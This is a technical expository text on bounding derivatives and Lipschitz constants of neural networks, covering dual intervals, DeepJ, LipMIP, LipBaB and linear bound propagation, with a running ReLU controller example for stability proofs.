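Running a program with its input's derivative part set to 1 computes the program's derivative. For sin(x²) at x = 3, the input is 3 + ε, its square is 9 + 6ε, and the sine of that is sin 9 + (6·cos 9)ε, or about 0.412 − 5.467ε. The coefficient of ε is the derivative, 2·3·cos 9. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026), which applies dual numbers to run-time safety filters for neural controllers, notes that they avoid the truncation error of estimating the slope from two nearby points.

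With several inputs, each run gives the derivatives with respect to one of them. That input starts with derivative part 1 and all others start with 0, and the derivative parts of the outputs form one column of the Jacobian. This is forward-mode differentiation, which takes one run per input to compute the full Jacobian. Reverse mode, which includes backpropagation, works from the outputs back to the inputs and takes one run per output.

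### From numbers to intervals

A dual interval [a, b] + [c, d]ε has one interval for the value and one for the derivative. The rules stay the same, with interval arithmetic for each operation:

- Addition: ([a, b] + [c, d]ε) + ([e, f] + [g, h]ε) has the value [a, b] + [e, f] and the derivative [c, d] + [g, h].
- Multiplication: the product of the same two has the value [a, b]·[e, f] and the derivative [a, b]·[g, h] + [c, d]·[e, f].
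- Smooth function φ: φ([a, b] + [c, d]ε) has the value φ([a, b]) and the derivative φ′([a, b])·[c, d], where φ([a, b]) and φ′([a, b]) are intervals that contain every value of φ and φ′ on [a, b].

Kinks come from branches, which return f₁ if f₀ > c and f₂ otherwise. If the interval for f₀ lies entirely above c, the analysis evaluates only f₁, and if it lies entirely below c, only f₂. If the interval contains c, the analysis evaluates both and joins the results by taking the smallest interval that contains them, for both the value and the derivative. ReLU is a branch that returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise. For an input [l, u] + [c, d]ε, the analysis gives the following results.

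| Input to the unit | Value of ReLU | Derivative of ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| l > 0 (on everywhere) | [l, u] | [c, d] |
| u < 0 (off everywhere) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| [l, u] contains 0 | [0, u] | Smallest interval containing 0, c and d |

At the single point x = 0 with derivative part 1, the last row gives [0, 1], which is the Clarke Jacobian of ReLU.

Only the value part of f₀ decides which sides to evaluate. A loose value bound can therefore spoil a derivative bound, as happens in a small example that Laurel and colleagues work through. An image has two pixels, with brightness 0.95 and 0.2. A contrast change of strength α turns each pixel p into (p − 0.5α)/(1 − α) and then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The new pixels enter a network with two hidden units and two outputs, all with the smooth activation function tanh. How fast do the outputs change with α, for α between 0 and 0.1? The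 analysis starts with α = [0, 0.1] + [1, 1]ε and treats the original pixels as constants. For the bright pixel it finds

0.95 − 0.5α = [0.9, 0.95] + [−0.5, −0.5]ε,

1 − α = [0.9, 1] + [−1, −1]ε,

and for their quotient, rounded outwards, [0.9, 1.06] + [0.4, 0.62]ε.

The true derivative of the quotient is 0.45/(1 − α)², which runs from 0.45 to 0.56, so the enclosure [0.4, 0.62] is only slightly too wide. The next step clips the quotient at 1. Its computed interval, [0.9, 1.06], contains 1, so the analysis joins the enclosure with 0, the derivative of the constant 1, and gets [0, 0.62]. The quotient actually reaches 1 only at the end of the range, where α = 0.1. If α stops at 0.09, no clipping happens, but the computed value interval still reaches 1.04, so the bound still includes the slope 0.

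After both layers, the derivatives of the two outputs lie in [−0.01, 0.19] and [−0.84, 0.012]. The largest absolute value, 0.84, is a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm. Differentiating by hand shows that the slope of the second output stays between about −0.43 and −0.38 for every α below 0.1, so the bound is about twice the true constant. The computed interval also contains 0, so it does not establish that the second output decreases throughout this range.

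### Edalat's derivative and the language of Sherman and colleagues

Computer scientists were calculating with sets of slopes before they applied the idea to neural networks. Abbas Edalat defined a derivative, the L-derivative, that uses pairs of points where Clarke uses limits. Let f have one output, and let B be a closed, bounded, convex set of slopes. Suppose that on some open set around x, every two points y and z satisfy

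f(y) − f(z) ∈ B·(y − z),

where the right side contains g·(y − z) for every g in B. Then B is a valid bound near x. The L-derivative at x is the intersection of all the sets that are valid on some open set around x. For ReLU at 0, the interval [0, 1] is valid and no smaller interval is, so the L-derivative is [0, 1].

As Zhou and colleagues recount, Edalat proved that the L-derivative equals the Clarke gradient for Lipschitz functions. His definition suits computation because any finite list of valid bounds with rational coordinates encloses the derivative, and adding bounds can only tighten the enclosure. Representing the sets of slopes as boxes simplifies the chain rule but loses accuracy. For the Euclidean length √(x₁² + x₂²) at the origin, the true set of slopes is the unit disc, and the smallest box containing it is the square [−1, 1]².

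The early systems built on this idea had a narrow scope. According to Laurel and colleagues, one required all inputs to lie in [−1, 1] and all Lipschitz constants to be below 1, another handled only functions of one variable, and several allowed only one output and no division. Most had no implementation.

*λ_S* (Sherman, Michel and Carbin, 2020) is a programming language that computes derivatives of functions with kinks, even through integrals and root-finding. The user states a precision and receives an interval that contains the true answer. For example, the derivative of ∫₀¹ ReLU(x − c) dx with respect to c at c = 0.6 is −0.4, and with a tolerance of 0.01 the language returns [−0.407, −0.398]. At the kink, x = 0.6, the slope is a whole interval, but a single point has no width and adds nothing to the integral. If a user asks for the slope of ReLU at 0 to within less than 1, the computation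 never ends, because the answer is the whole interval [0, 1]. Sherman and colleagues say that the language is often too slow for practical use. It also mainly handles derivatives at single points, while a safety proof needs them over regions.

### DeepJ and its two theorems

Laurel and colleagues added branches to the basic part of that language and built DeepJ, an analyser for regions of inputs. A DeepJ program starts from variables and constants. It can add, multiply and divide, apply smooth functions such as sine, exponential, logarithm and tanh, stack several outputs into one, and branch, but it cannot use recursion or unbounded loops. These operations can express absolute values, maxima, ReLU and convolutional networks, and the equations of many plants.

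For a program f and a box X of inputs, the Interval Clarke Jacobian ∂ᴵ(f, X) is an interval matrix defined recursively on the structure of f. The matrix for a sum is the interval sum of the two matrices. For a product it is f₁(X)·∂ᴵ(f₂, X) + f₂(X)·∂ᴵ(f₁, X), and the other operations have similar rules. If an operation might be undefined somewhere in the box, as when the interval for a divisor contains 0, the result is the set of all matrices, which is sound but useless.

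The soundness theorem states that for every such program f, every box X and every point x in X,

∂f(x) ⊆ ∂ᴵ(f, X).

Laurel and colleagues prove it one operation at a time. For a sum, ∂(f₁ + f₂)(x) lies inside ∂f₁(x) + ∂f₂(x) by Clarke's sum rule. The earlier steps of the proof show that each of these two sets lies inside its interval matrix, so their sum lies inside the sum of the matrices. Replacing each entry of the final matrix with the larger absolute value of its two endpoints and taking the largest row sum gives a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm.

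The second theorem is that running the program once per input with dual intervals gives exactly the matrix ∂ᴵ(f, X). Software can therefore compute the matrix with forward passes, which are easier to implement than the recursive definition that is convenient for proofs. DeepJ is written in C++ and redefines the arithmetic operators so that ordinary network code runs on dual intervals.

Dual intervals compute one column of the Jacobian per forward pass, but they avoid the error that partial Clarke derivatives cause for min(|x₁|, |x₂|) at the origin, where the true Clarke Jacobian is a diamond. In the pass for x₁, |x₁| and |x₂| both have value 0, and their derivatives are [−1, 1] and 0. Because the values tie, the pass takes the interval hull of both derivatives, which is [−1, 1]. The pass for x₂ also gives [−1, 1], and the resulting square contains the diamond.

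Apart from branches, a pass takes only a constant factor more computation than evaluating the function. Multiplying two dual intervals takes three interval products, or 12 ordinary multiplications. The value parts are the same in every pass, so they need computing only once, and the passes can run in parallel. Each quantity consists of two intervals, however long the program is.

Undecided branches remove this guarantee. The analysis has to evaluate both sides, and if each side contains another undecided branch, there are four cases, and a further level of nesting makes eight. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of operations in the program. A ReLU unit adds little work, since one side returns an input the program has already computed and the other returns zero, but nested conditions add more. Laurel and colleagues saw the exponential growth when they analysed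 image rotations over ranges wider than ±0.1 radians, or about ±6 degrees.

### Who checks that a branch is continuous

The soundness theorem requires the two sides of a branch to agree at every point where f₀ = c. This excludes, for example, a branch that returns 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise. Both sides have derivative 0, so joining them gives [0, 0] and a Lipschitz bound of 0, which is wrong because the function jumps at x = 0. ReLU meets the condition because x and 0 agree at x = 0.

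No algorithm can check this condition for all programs. Laurel and colleagues prove this from a theorem that Daniel Richardson published in 1969, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every expression built from functions such as the sine, the exponential and the absolute value, whether it is zero everywhere. If an algorithm could check the condition for every branch, we could give it a branch with any such expression as f₁, zero as f₂, and the constant c as f₀. Since f₀ = c at every point, f₁ and f₂ would have to agree everywhere, which happens exactly when the expression is zero everywhere. The algorithm could therefore decide whether each such expression is zero everywhere, which contradicts Richardson's result.

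The programmer must therefore guarantee continuity, perhaps using a separate analysis that is sometimes inconclusive. Other languages, including the one by Sherman and colleagues, avoid the problem by offering only operators that are always continuous, such as maximum and minimum. A pure ReLU controller is always continuous. Continuity needs checking when an engineer wraps the network in a hand-written rule, such as full braking below a certain distance. Such a rule usually makes the command jump, and the Clarke Jacobian does not exist at a jump.

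### The running example

The controller u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) has one input, so a single pass is enough. On the region [−1, 1] the pass gives:

- x = [−1, 1] + [1, 1]ε
- ReLU(x) = [0, 1] + [0, 1]ε
- ReLU(−x) = [0, 1] + [−1, 0]ε
- u = [−2, 2] + [−4, 0]ε
- x + u = [−3, 3] + [−3, 1]ε

The analysis gives [−4, 0] for the controller's slope, which is −2 everywhere, and [−3, 1] for the closed loop's slope, which is −1 everywhere. A stability proof needs the upper end of the closed loop's interval to be negative, so the analysis doesn't prove stability. As with the stacking rule, the two ends of [−4, 0] come from activation patterns that never occur.

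On [0.1, 1] the first unit is on everywhere and the second is off everywhere. The analysis returns

u = [−2, −0.2] + [−2, −2]ε,

and for the closed loop [−1.9, 0.8] + [−1, −1]ε. The slope is exactly right, while the value interval still allows the state to grow. Combining the slope with the value at one state settles the matter. At x = 0.1 the closed loop has ẋ = −0.1, and a slope of −1 from there on gives ẋ = −x across the region. By symmetry, ẋ is positive on [−1, −0.1]. Every trajectory that starts in [−1, 1] therefore enters [−0.1, 0.1] and stays there, and the same argument works with any smaller positive number in place of 0.1. What remains unproved is that the state converges to 0 itself.

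Shrinking the region around 0 doesn't close this gap. If an interval contains 0, the input intervals of both units also contain 0, so both derivatives come from the last row of the ReLU table. That row gives [0, 1] for the first unit and [−1, 0] for the second. The result is therefore [−4, 0] for [−1, 1], for [−10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁹] and for the single point 0. However finely we split [−1, 1], at least one piece contains 0 and keeps the loose bound.

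This depends on the two units switching at the same state. Suppose training had left a small bias in the second unit, so that the controller is u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x − 0.001). The second unit now switches at x = −0.001, and the analysis is exact on small enough intervals. A slope of 0 is now correct, because both units are off for x between −0.001 and 0. The closed loop there is ẋ = x, so the state drifts away from 0 until it settles at −0.002. The bound [−4, 0] is loose for the original controller, but it covers the slopes that tiny changes to the biases could produce.

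Smooth units don't have this difficulty. Softplus, s(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU that satisfies s(x) − s(−x) = x, so the controller −2·s(x) + 2·s(−x) also computes exactly −2x. On [−1, 1] the slope of s lies between about 0.27 and 0.73. An analyser that treats s as a single smooth function gets a controller slope between about −2.92 and −1.08, so the closed loop's slope is below −0.07, which proves stability on the whole region in one pass. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) constructs interval matrices for networks with differentiable activation functions and proves that they are exact when the box is a single point and that a smaller box never gives a larger enclosure. Exactness at a point fails for the ReLU version of the running example at x = 0.

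### Experiments on image classifiers

Laurel and colleagues tested DeepJ on ReLU networks that classify images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The largest network had four convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and more than 62,000 neurons. The researchers examined how fast the network's output scores change as an image becomes hazier, gains contrast or rotates. Each change has one parameter, so one pass is enough. Haze and contrast strength ranged up to 0.63, and rotation ranged up to about 18 degrees in either direction.

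No earlier tool handled these combinations of network and image change, so the baseline was a simpler calculation. It multiplies a local Lipschitz constant for the image change, which DeepJ also supplies, by a global constant for the network, the product of its layers' norms. DeepJ's bounds were smaller in every case, often by several orders of magnitude. This is fair evidence that local analysis helps, but the baseline is weak because it relies on the product of layer norms.

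Splitting the parameter's range and keeping the largest bound over the pieces gave tighter results but took longer. The following figures are for the largest CIFAR10 network, and the times are medians for 100 images on a 14-core processor.

| Image change | Time without splitting | Time with 25 pieces | Average range certified free of stationary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze | 14.7 s | 361 s | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
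| Contrast | 14.7 s | 358 s | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rotation | 84 s | 881 s | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ radians |

Splitting the range can also save time, because narrower intervals leave fewer branches undecided. In the slowest rotation runs, the analysis took 475 seconds with five pieces and 735 seconds without splitting.

Many of the bounds are enormous. For the largest CIFAR10 network, the result charts span about 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for haze and about 10⁹ to 10¹² for rotation, including the baseline. A bound of 10⁹ per radian allows a rotation of one millionth of a radian to change a score by 1,000, which is too loose to be useful for predicting how the classifier responds to a visible rotation. The haze bounds were much smaller for the smaller CIFAR10 network, which has two convolutional layers, with a chart spanning about 10 to 10⁵. In a deep network, each layer receives derivative intervals that are already too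 wide and widens them further.

The last column of the table comes from a second use of the Jacobian. At a stationary point, such as a local maximum of a score, the Clarke set contains zero. If the computed interval for a derivative lies entirely above or below zero, the region has no such point. Laurel and colleagues cut each range into 25 pieces and added up the widths of those where the derivative of the correct class's score had a certified sign. They then averaged the best totals over 100 images. The certified ranges were wider for MNIST, up to 0.018 for contrast on the smaller convolutional network. They shrank as fully connected networks grew from three layers to nine.

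In the rotation experiment on the largest CIFAR10 network, the analysis certified nothing for at least 95 of the 100 images. The narrowest pieces were about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ radians wide, so certifying even one piece for each of six images would have raised the average above the reported 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

This second test is closer to the control problem. A stability proof for the running example must show that a slope lies below −1, so it also depends on which side of a number an interval falls. A Lipschitz bound can be twice the true value and still be useful, but an interval that crosses the critical number does not show which side the slope is on.

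### Rounding errors

The theorems assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after most floating-point operations, so an interval can slightly miss a true slope. Laurel and colleagues therefore also wrote a version of DeepJ that is sound for floating-point arithmetic. Its intervals cover every rounding mode and every order in which the machine might carry out the operations. This version took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long as the ordinary one, and the Lipschitz bounds from the two versions differed by less than one part in ten billion.

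Rounding cannot always be ignored, even though this difference is small. Zhou and colleagues tested a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs on a box of radius 10⁻⁷ containing a point where both hidden units switch. Their own method, which rounds every interval outwards, gave a Lipschitz constant of 0.3227 for the first output. Three other tools, including the one by Jordan and Dimakis, gave 0.0411, which is 87% too low, even though the theory behind all three is sound.

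Errors this large are possible because a unit's slope jumps at zero. A rounding error changes the unit's input only slightly, but if it puts the input on the wrong side of zero, the unit's entire contribution to the Jacobian disappears. When Zhou and colleagues enlarged the box, the three tools gave the correct answer. On an MNIST network, with a box away from such a crossing, their results were too low by less than one part in ten million. The danger is therefore limited to small boxes near a crossing, but it matters for a controller in which several units switch at a nonzero target state, because the stability proof has to examine small boxes around that state.

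Rounding failures also occur in current software. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) found inputs at which a lower bound from one mode of the verification library auto-LiRPA was above the true value. The paper attributes this to floating-point arithmetic rather than to the method's mathematics. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) instead defines the network over floating-point numbers, as the machine computes it, and gives an interval analysis that is sound for the rounded network. That analysis bounds the network's values and would need to be extended to bound its slopes.

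### From images to controllers

The DeepJ experiments show that the method can process large networks, and how loose its bounds become in deep ones. None of the experiments involved a controller, so they don't show whether the bounds would be tight enough for a stability proof. That depends on the controller, the plant and the size of the region.

The number of passes suits control because each input needs one pass and a controller usually has few inputs. A pendulum has two states, an angle and a speed, and the quadrotor model of Harapanahalli and colleagues has ten. Differentiating an image classifier with respect to its pixels would take 784 passes for an MNIST image and 3,072 for a CIFAR10 image. Laurel and colleagues avoided this by differentiating with respect to one or two parameters of the image change.

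For the controller alone, reverse mode might need even fewer passes, since many plants have fewer control inputs than states. But the closed loop has as many outputs as inputs, so both modes need the same number of passes. Forward passes can also handle the plant and the controller together. In suitable units, an upright pendulum with angle θ and speed ω obeys ω̇ = sin θ + u. For θ in [0, 0.1], the pass for θ bounds the derivative of sin θ by cos([0, 0.1]), or about [0.995, 1], and adds the controller's derivative to it. The sum bounds the signed value of an entry of the closed loop's Jacobian.

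Splitting takes much longer as the number of states grows. Dividing the ranges of two parameters, contrast and haze, into nine pieces each gives 81 boxes. For the largest CIFAR10 network, this raised the median time for ten images from about 9 seconds to 224 seconds. Zhou and colleagues, whose method also relies on splitting, estimated that it can handle around ten inputs in practice under favourable conditions, although its run time grew only about linearly with the network's depth and width. A controller with many states therefore needs tighter bounds on each box, which later analysers such as Pasado aim to provide.

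## Exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks

The dual-interval bound [−4, 0] on the running controller's slope is loose because it includes two activation patterns, both units on and both units off, that no range of inputs produces. An exact method determines which patterns occur.

As long as the pattern stays fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant. It has one Jacobian J_A for each pattern A, and so only finitely many in total. On an open convex region X,

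L(f, X) = max ‖J_A‖,

where the maximum runs over the patterns that occur on some open part of X.

There are usually far fewer such patterns than the layer sizes suggest. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units each, the number of linear regions grows at most like n^(kd), a known bound restated in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). In a controller with two states and one hidden layer of 64 units, each unit switches along a line in the plane, and 64 lines cut the plane into at most 2,081 pieces, compared with 2⁶⁴ conceivable patterns. With ten states, the same layer can produce about 184 billion pieces.

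### How hard the problem is

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing the ℓ₂ constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues extended this to every ℓp norm. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any constant c > 0, where d is the number of inputs. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT has no algorithm faster than exponential time.

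The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and the size of the largest one is hard to approximate. The network has one input and one second-hidden-layer unit for each vertex. A vertex's unit turns on only if its own input is near 1 or above and the inputs of all its neighbours are near −1 or below, so the units of two neighbours are never on together. Each unit that is on adds at most 1 to the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient, and a suitable input makes all of them add exactly 1. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, which is 1 for a triangle and 2 for a path of three vertices.

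These hard networks have as many inputs as the graph has vertices, while a controller may have two or ten. If the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed, a program can enumerate all the linear regions in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. Froese and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable under the same hypothesis, so enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for a constant number of inputs if the number of layers can grow. Exact computation is therefore most favourable for shallow controllers with few states.

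Convex networks are an exception, though few trained controllers are convex. Suppose f(x) = Σ cᵢ·ReLU(aᵢ·x + bᵢ) with every cᵢ ≥ 0. Each gradient is the sum of some of the vectors cᵢaᵢ, and the convex hull of all such sums is a zonotope. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest norm in that zonotope. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) also uses this link. The ℓ∞ constant is the largest value of Σ cᵢ·max(0, aᵢ·s) over the 2^d vectors s with entries ±1, so a network with ten inputs requires 1,024 sums, however many units the layer has.

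### LipMIP: the search as an integer program

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the exact Lipschitz constant with a mixed-integer solver, which takes exponential time in the worst case. The solver maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. LipMIP encodes both the forward pass and backpropagation as such constraints.

Each ReLU unit gets a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Interval arithmetic first supplies bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on the unit's input z. If l is negative and u is positive, the constraints

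l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

tie a to the sign of z: a = 1 requires z ≥ 0, and a = 0 requires z ≤ 0. (The corresponding constraints in the paper's appendix have no solution for z between −1 and 0, so a programmer should use the form above.)

The variable a then does two jobs. In the forward pass the unit outputs a·z, and in the backward pass it turns an incoming derivative t into a·t. A product of two variables is not linear, but if t lies between p ≤ 0 and q ≥ 0, four linear inequalities express y = a·t:

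p·a ≤ y ≤ q·a,

t − q(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ t − p(1 − a).

With a = 0 the first line forces y = 0, and with a = 1 the second line forces y = t. Because the same a appears in both passes, the solver can combine slopes only if a single input x in the region allows all of them. Interval arithmetic does not link the units in this way.

The solver maximises the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient to get the ℓ∞ constant, or the gradient's largest absolute entry to get the ℓ₁ constant. For networks with several outputs, LipMIP also accepts any output norm whose dual unit ball can be described by linear constraints, possibly with integer variables. It does not cover the ℓ₂ norm. Stability proofs need signed slopes, which the solver can find by maximising or minimising a single entry of the Jacobian under the same constraints.

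### The general-position condition

At z = 0 the constraints allow both a = 0 and a = 1, independently for each unit. LipMIP therefore searches over everything the chain rule could return at a kink, which can include elements outside the Clarke Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis rule this out by requiring the network to be in general position. For every set of k units, the inputs where all k switch at once must form a finite union of polytopes of dimension d − k. In the plane, one unit switches along line segments, two switch together only at isolated points, and three never switch together.

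The condition works because a point where k units switch then touches 2^k linear regions, one for each way of setting those units on or off. Every combination the chain rule can use at that point therefore occurs in a neighbouring region. The chain rule's possible answers can still miss some averages of these regions' gradients that belong to the Clarke Jacobian, although the two sets are equal according to the paper's theorem. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁)) at the origin, the chain rule returns (s₁ − 2s₁s₂, s₂) for s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. The Clarke Jacobian contains (½, ½), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the chain rule cannot return it because s₂ = ½ makes the first entry 0. LipMIP's answer is still correct, because the two sets have the same corners and a norm reaches its maximum over each set at a corner.

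Jordan and Dimakis also proved that the parameter settings for which a network is not in general position have measure zero. The survey by Luo and colleagues omits the general-position condition from the chain-rule result, but the running controller shows that it is needed. Its two units both switch at x = 0, whereas general position would require that they never switch together, because d − k = 1 − 2 = −1. The solver may set both variables to 1 at x = 0, and LipMIP then returns a Lipschitz constant of 4 instead of 2.

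### LipBaB: cutting along the kinks

LipBaB, by Bhowmick and colleagues, searches the linear regions directly with branch-and-bound. It first propagates the input box through the network and marks each unit as on, off or undecided. To reduce the dependency problem, it keeps each unit's input as a linear expression for as long as it can, and gives each undecided unit a new variable. It then multiplies the weight matrices, using the interval [0, 1] for each undecided slope. Taking the largest absolute value in each entry of the product gives a matrix whose norm is an upper bound on L.

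The program repeatedly takes the piece of the region with the highest upper bound and picks an undecided unit in the first layer that has one. All earlier layers are decided on that piece, so the unit's input z is a linear function of x. The program splits the piece in two, adding the constraint z > 0 to one part and z < 0 to the other. It uses linear programming to find and discard empty pieces, then recomputes the bound on those that remain. A piece with no undecided units has a single Jacobian, whose norm is a lower bound on L. The search ends when the highest upper bound equals the best lower bound. If p linear regions meet the box, the program examines at most 2p − 1 pieces, including the original box and the intermediate pieces, and usually far fewer. The method handles every ℓp norm, including ℓ₂, and can compute global constants by starting with every unit undecided and no limits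 on the input.

The test networks in both papers are small, and those in the table have at most 90 hidden units. The times are for exact answers. The two groups used different machines, so the table does not show which method is faster.

| Method | Layer sizes, from input to output | Input region | Norm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipBaB | 4, 5, 5, 3 | [0, 1]⁴ | ℓ₂ | 0.09 s |
| LipBaB | 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | [0, 0.1]¹⁰ | ℓ₂ | 3.35 s |
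| LipBaB | 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | [0, 0.1]¹⁰ | ℓ₂ | 78.9 s |
| LipMIP | 16, 16, 16, 2 | Unit cube | ℓ₁ | 18.8 s |
| LipMIP | 10, 20, 30, 20, 2 | Unit cube | ℓ∞ | 38.8 s |
| LipMIP | 784, 20, 20, 20, 2 | Within 0.1 of a random point | ℓ∞ | 69.2 s |

LipMIP's times are averages, and the individual times vary widely. In the last row, for networks that classify MNIST digits as 1 or 7, the standard deviation is 70 seconds.

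Both programs give a valid upper bound if the user stops them early. For LipBaB's largest network, the first ℓ₂ bound was 139.8 after 0.2 seconds. After 19 seconds it had fallen to 30.7, and the program could certify that this was less than twice the exact value, which was 19.5. Jordan and Dimakis found that stopping early saved less time on a set of random networks, where a bound guaranteed to within 10% took 356 seconds on average and the exact answer took 363.

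Exact constants also show how inaccurate the faster methods are. On the MNIST network in the table, a bound from interval arithmetic on the gradient was 63% too high on average, and the product of layer norms, converted to the ℓ∞ norm, was 213% too high. Taking the largest gradient at 1,000 random points gave a value 42% too low, so even dense sampling can miss the steepest part of a small network. On the synthetic task with ten inputs, the interval bound was 388% too high. The errors also grew during training, which is a problem for certifying fully trained controllers.

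### The running example, solved and then disturbed

LipBaB starts with the controller from the running example on the open interval from −1 to 1. Both units are undecided, so its first bound is 4. It then cuts at x = 0. For x > 0 the first unit is on and the second is off, and for x < 0 the reverse holds. The units cannot both be on, because that would require x > 0 and −x > 0, and they cannot both be off for the same reason. Both pieces have slope −2, so the upper and lower bounds meet at L = 2 after three pieces, including the original interval. The exact slope is therefore −2 throughout, the closed loop has slope −1, and the state converges to 0 itself. Splitting into boxes could not prove this, because one box always contained the kink.

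Even this small proof depends on the solver. Bhowmick and colleagues used one that tolerates constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁷, and they warn that it can, in rare cases, accept a pattern that does not exist. The point x = 0 lies on the boundary of both constraints, x > 0 and −x > 0, so a solver with any tolerance may accept "both on" and report L = 4, which is too high but sound. Requiring a safety margin in each constraint would remove the false pattern, but it could also remove a real but very thin region, and then the bound might be too low.

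A bias of 0.001 in the second unit was enough to make the state drift away from 0. Now shift the first unit's kink instead, to a small δ > 0:

u = −2·ReLU(x − δ) + 2·ReLU(−x).

The command changes by at most 2δ at any state, but the closed loop now has three parts.

| State | Units that are on | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | Second | ẋ = −x |
| 0 < x < δ | Neither | ẋ = x |
| x > δ | First | ẋ = −x + 2δ |

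Again the origin is unstable, and a state that starts just above 0 settles at 2δ. If δ is negative, both units are on between δ and 0, where the controller's slope is −4. Networks arbitrarily close to the original therefore attain both ends of the interval [−4, 0]. The exact range of slopes jumps as soon as δ is nonzero, so it is not a continuous function of the weights.

This limits the value of the exact proof. The proof is correct but applies to only one set of weights, and rounding a bias to fewer digits could make its conclusion false, even though such a small change would hardly affect the machine. A more useful claim is that every trajectory from [−1, 1] ends up within 2|δ| of the origin. This holds for the original controller and for every small shift in either direction, and dual intervals are enough to prove it because they are exact away from the kinks. An engineer who wants a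 slope bound that covers such shifts can also give LipMIP the biases as extra variables with small ranges, since the constraints stay linear. For the running controller, this gives the exact bound [−4, 0].

Looseness is not always a warning of this kind. The gap between 139.8 and 19.5 for LipBaB's largest network arose in an ordinary trained network, which is almost certainly in general position. A small enough change to its weights therefore creates no new patterns inside the region, and the Lipschitz constant stays near 19.5. In this case the loose bound could make a valid safety proof fail needlessly, so an exact search would be worth the time.

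### Exact computation in 2025 and 2026

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB to every continuous piecewise linear network, including those with leaky ReLU, MaxPool or units that sort their inputs. Splittgerber knew of only two earlier methods for computing the exact constant of general networks, LipMIP and LipBaB, both limited to ReLU. ExLipBaB also evaluates the Jacobian at a few random points before the search begins, which gives it a useful lower bound and lets it discard pieces sooner. The worst-case run time is still exponential, and Splittgerber recommends exact methods mainly for small models in sensitive applications and for testing faster bounds.

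In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues likewise describe LipMIP as exact on bounded regions but requiring considerably more computation than the alternatives. The hardness results make it unlikely that any algorithm is fast on every network. Exact computation is still feasible for a controller with a few states and several dozen units, at least on a small region, but a proof that covers thousands of regions may not be able to spend a minute on each. Jordan and Dimakis also offered a faster version of LipMIP that lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. On the MNIST network it took 0.23 seconds instead of 69, and its bound was 39% too high.

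## Faster and tighter bounds on the Jacobian

Exact search can take a minute or more on a single region, and interval passes often return bounds too wide to prove anything. Several methods between these two keep some of the relations between quantities that interval arithmetic discards, and still run on networks with thousands of units.

In the running example, interval arithmetic on the values could not rule out growth near 0 because it treats x and u as independent. An analyser can rule it out by recording u as an expression in x. For states from 0 to r, the first unit passes its input through and the second returns 0, so u = −2x and x + u simplifies to −x. The sum also simplifies to −x for states from −r to 0. This proves that ẋ = −x on both sides of the origin, so the state converges to 0.

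A single linear expression is exact only if each unit stays on or stays off throughout the region. If a unit is on for some inputs in the region and off for others, the analyser has to approximate, and the methods differ in which relations they preserve.

### Linear bounds for values and derivatives

Linear bound propagation encloses each unit's output between two linear functions of its input. Take a ReLU unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0. The upper function is the line through the two ends of the graph,

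ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

and the lower function can be any line s·z with s between 0 and 1. To bound the network's output from above, the program writes it as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. It replaces each unit by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of units one layer earlier, and the program repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. Terms in the same variable cancel along the way, before the program inserts any interval.

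Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extended this technique from values to the Clarke Jacobian. Software already represents a network as a graph of operations, and they attach a second graph that carries out the chain rule. For weight matrices W₁, …, Wₙ, this backward graph starts from Jₙ = Wₙ and computes

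Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ Δᵢ Wᵢ for i = n − 1, …, 1.

The diagonal matrix Δᵢ holds the slopes of the units in layer i, and an undecided unit's slope can be anything in [0, 1]. The program first bounds the values in the original graph to find which units are undecided. It then bounds J₁, the Jacobian of the whole network, by substituting through J₂, J₃ and so on to Jₙ, whose entries are known numbers.

The difficult step is the product δJ, where δ is the slope of an undecided unit and J is the derivative that reaches it from the later layers. If J is never negative, the product lies between 0 and J, and both of these are already linear. If J can have either sign, say between L < 0 and U > 0, the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0), which have kinks. Shi and colleagues replace these two functions by straight lines through their ends:

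−L(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ δJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

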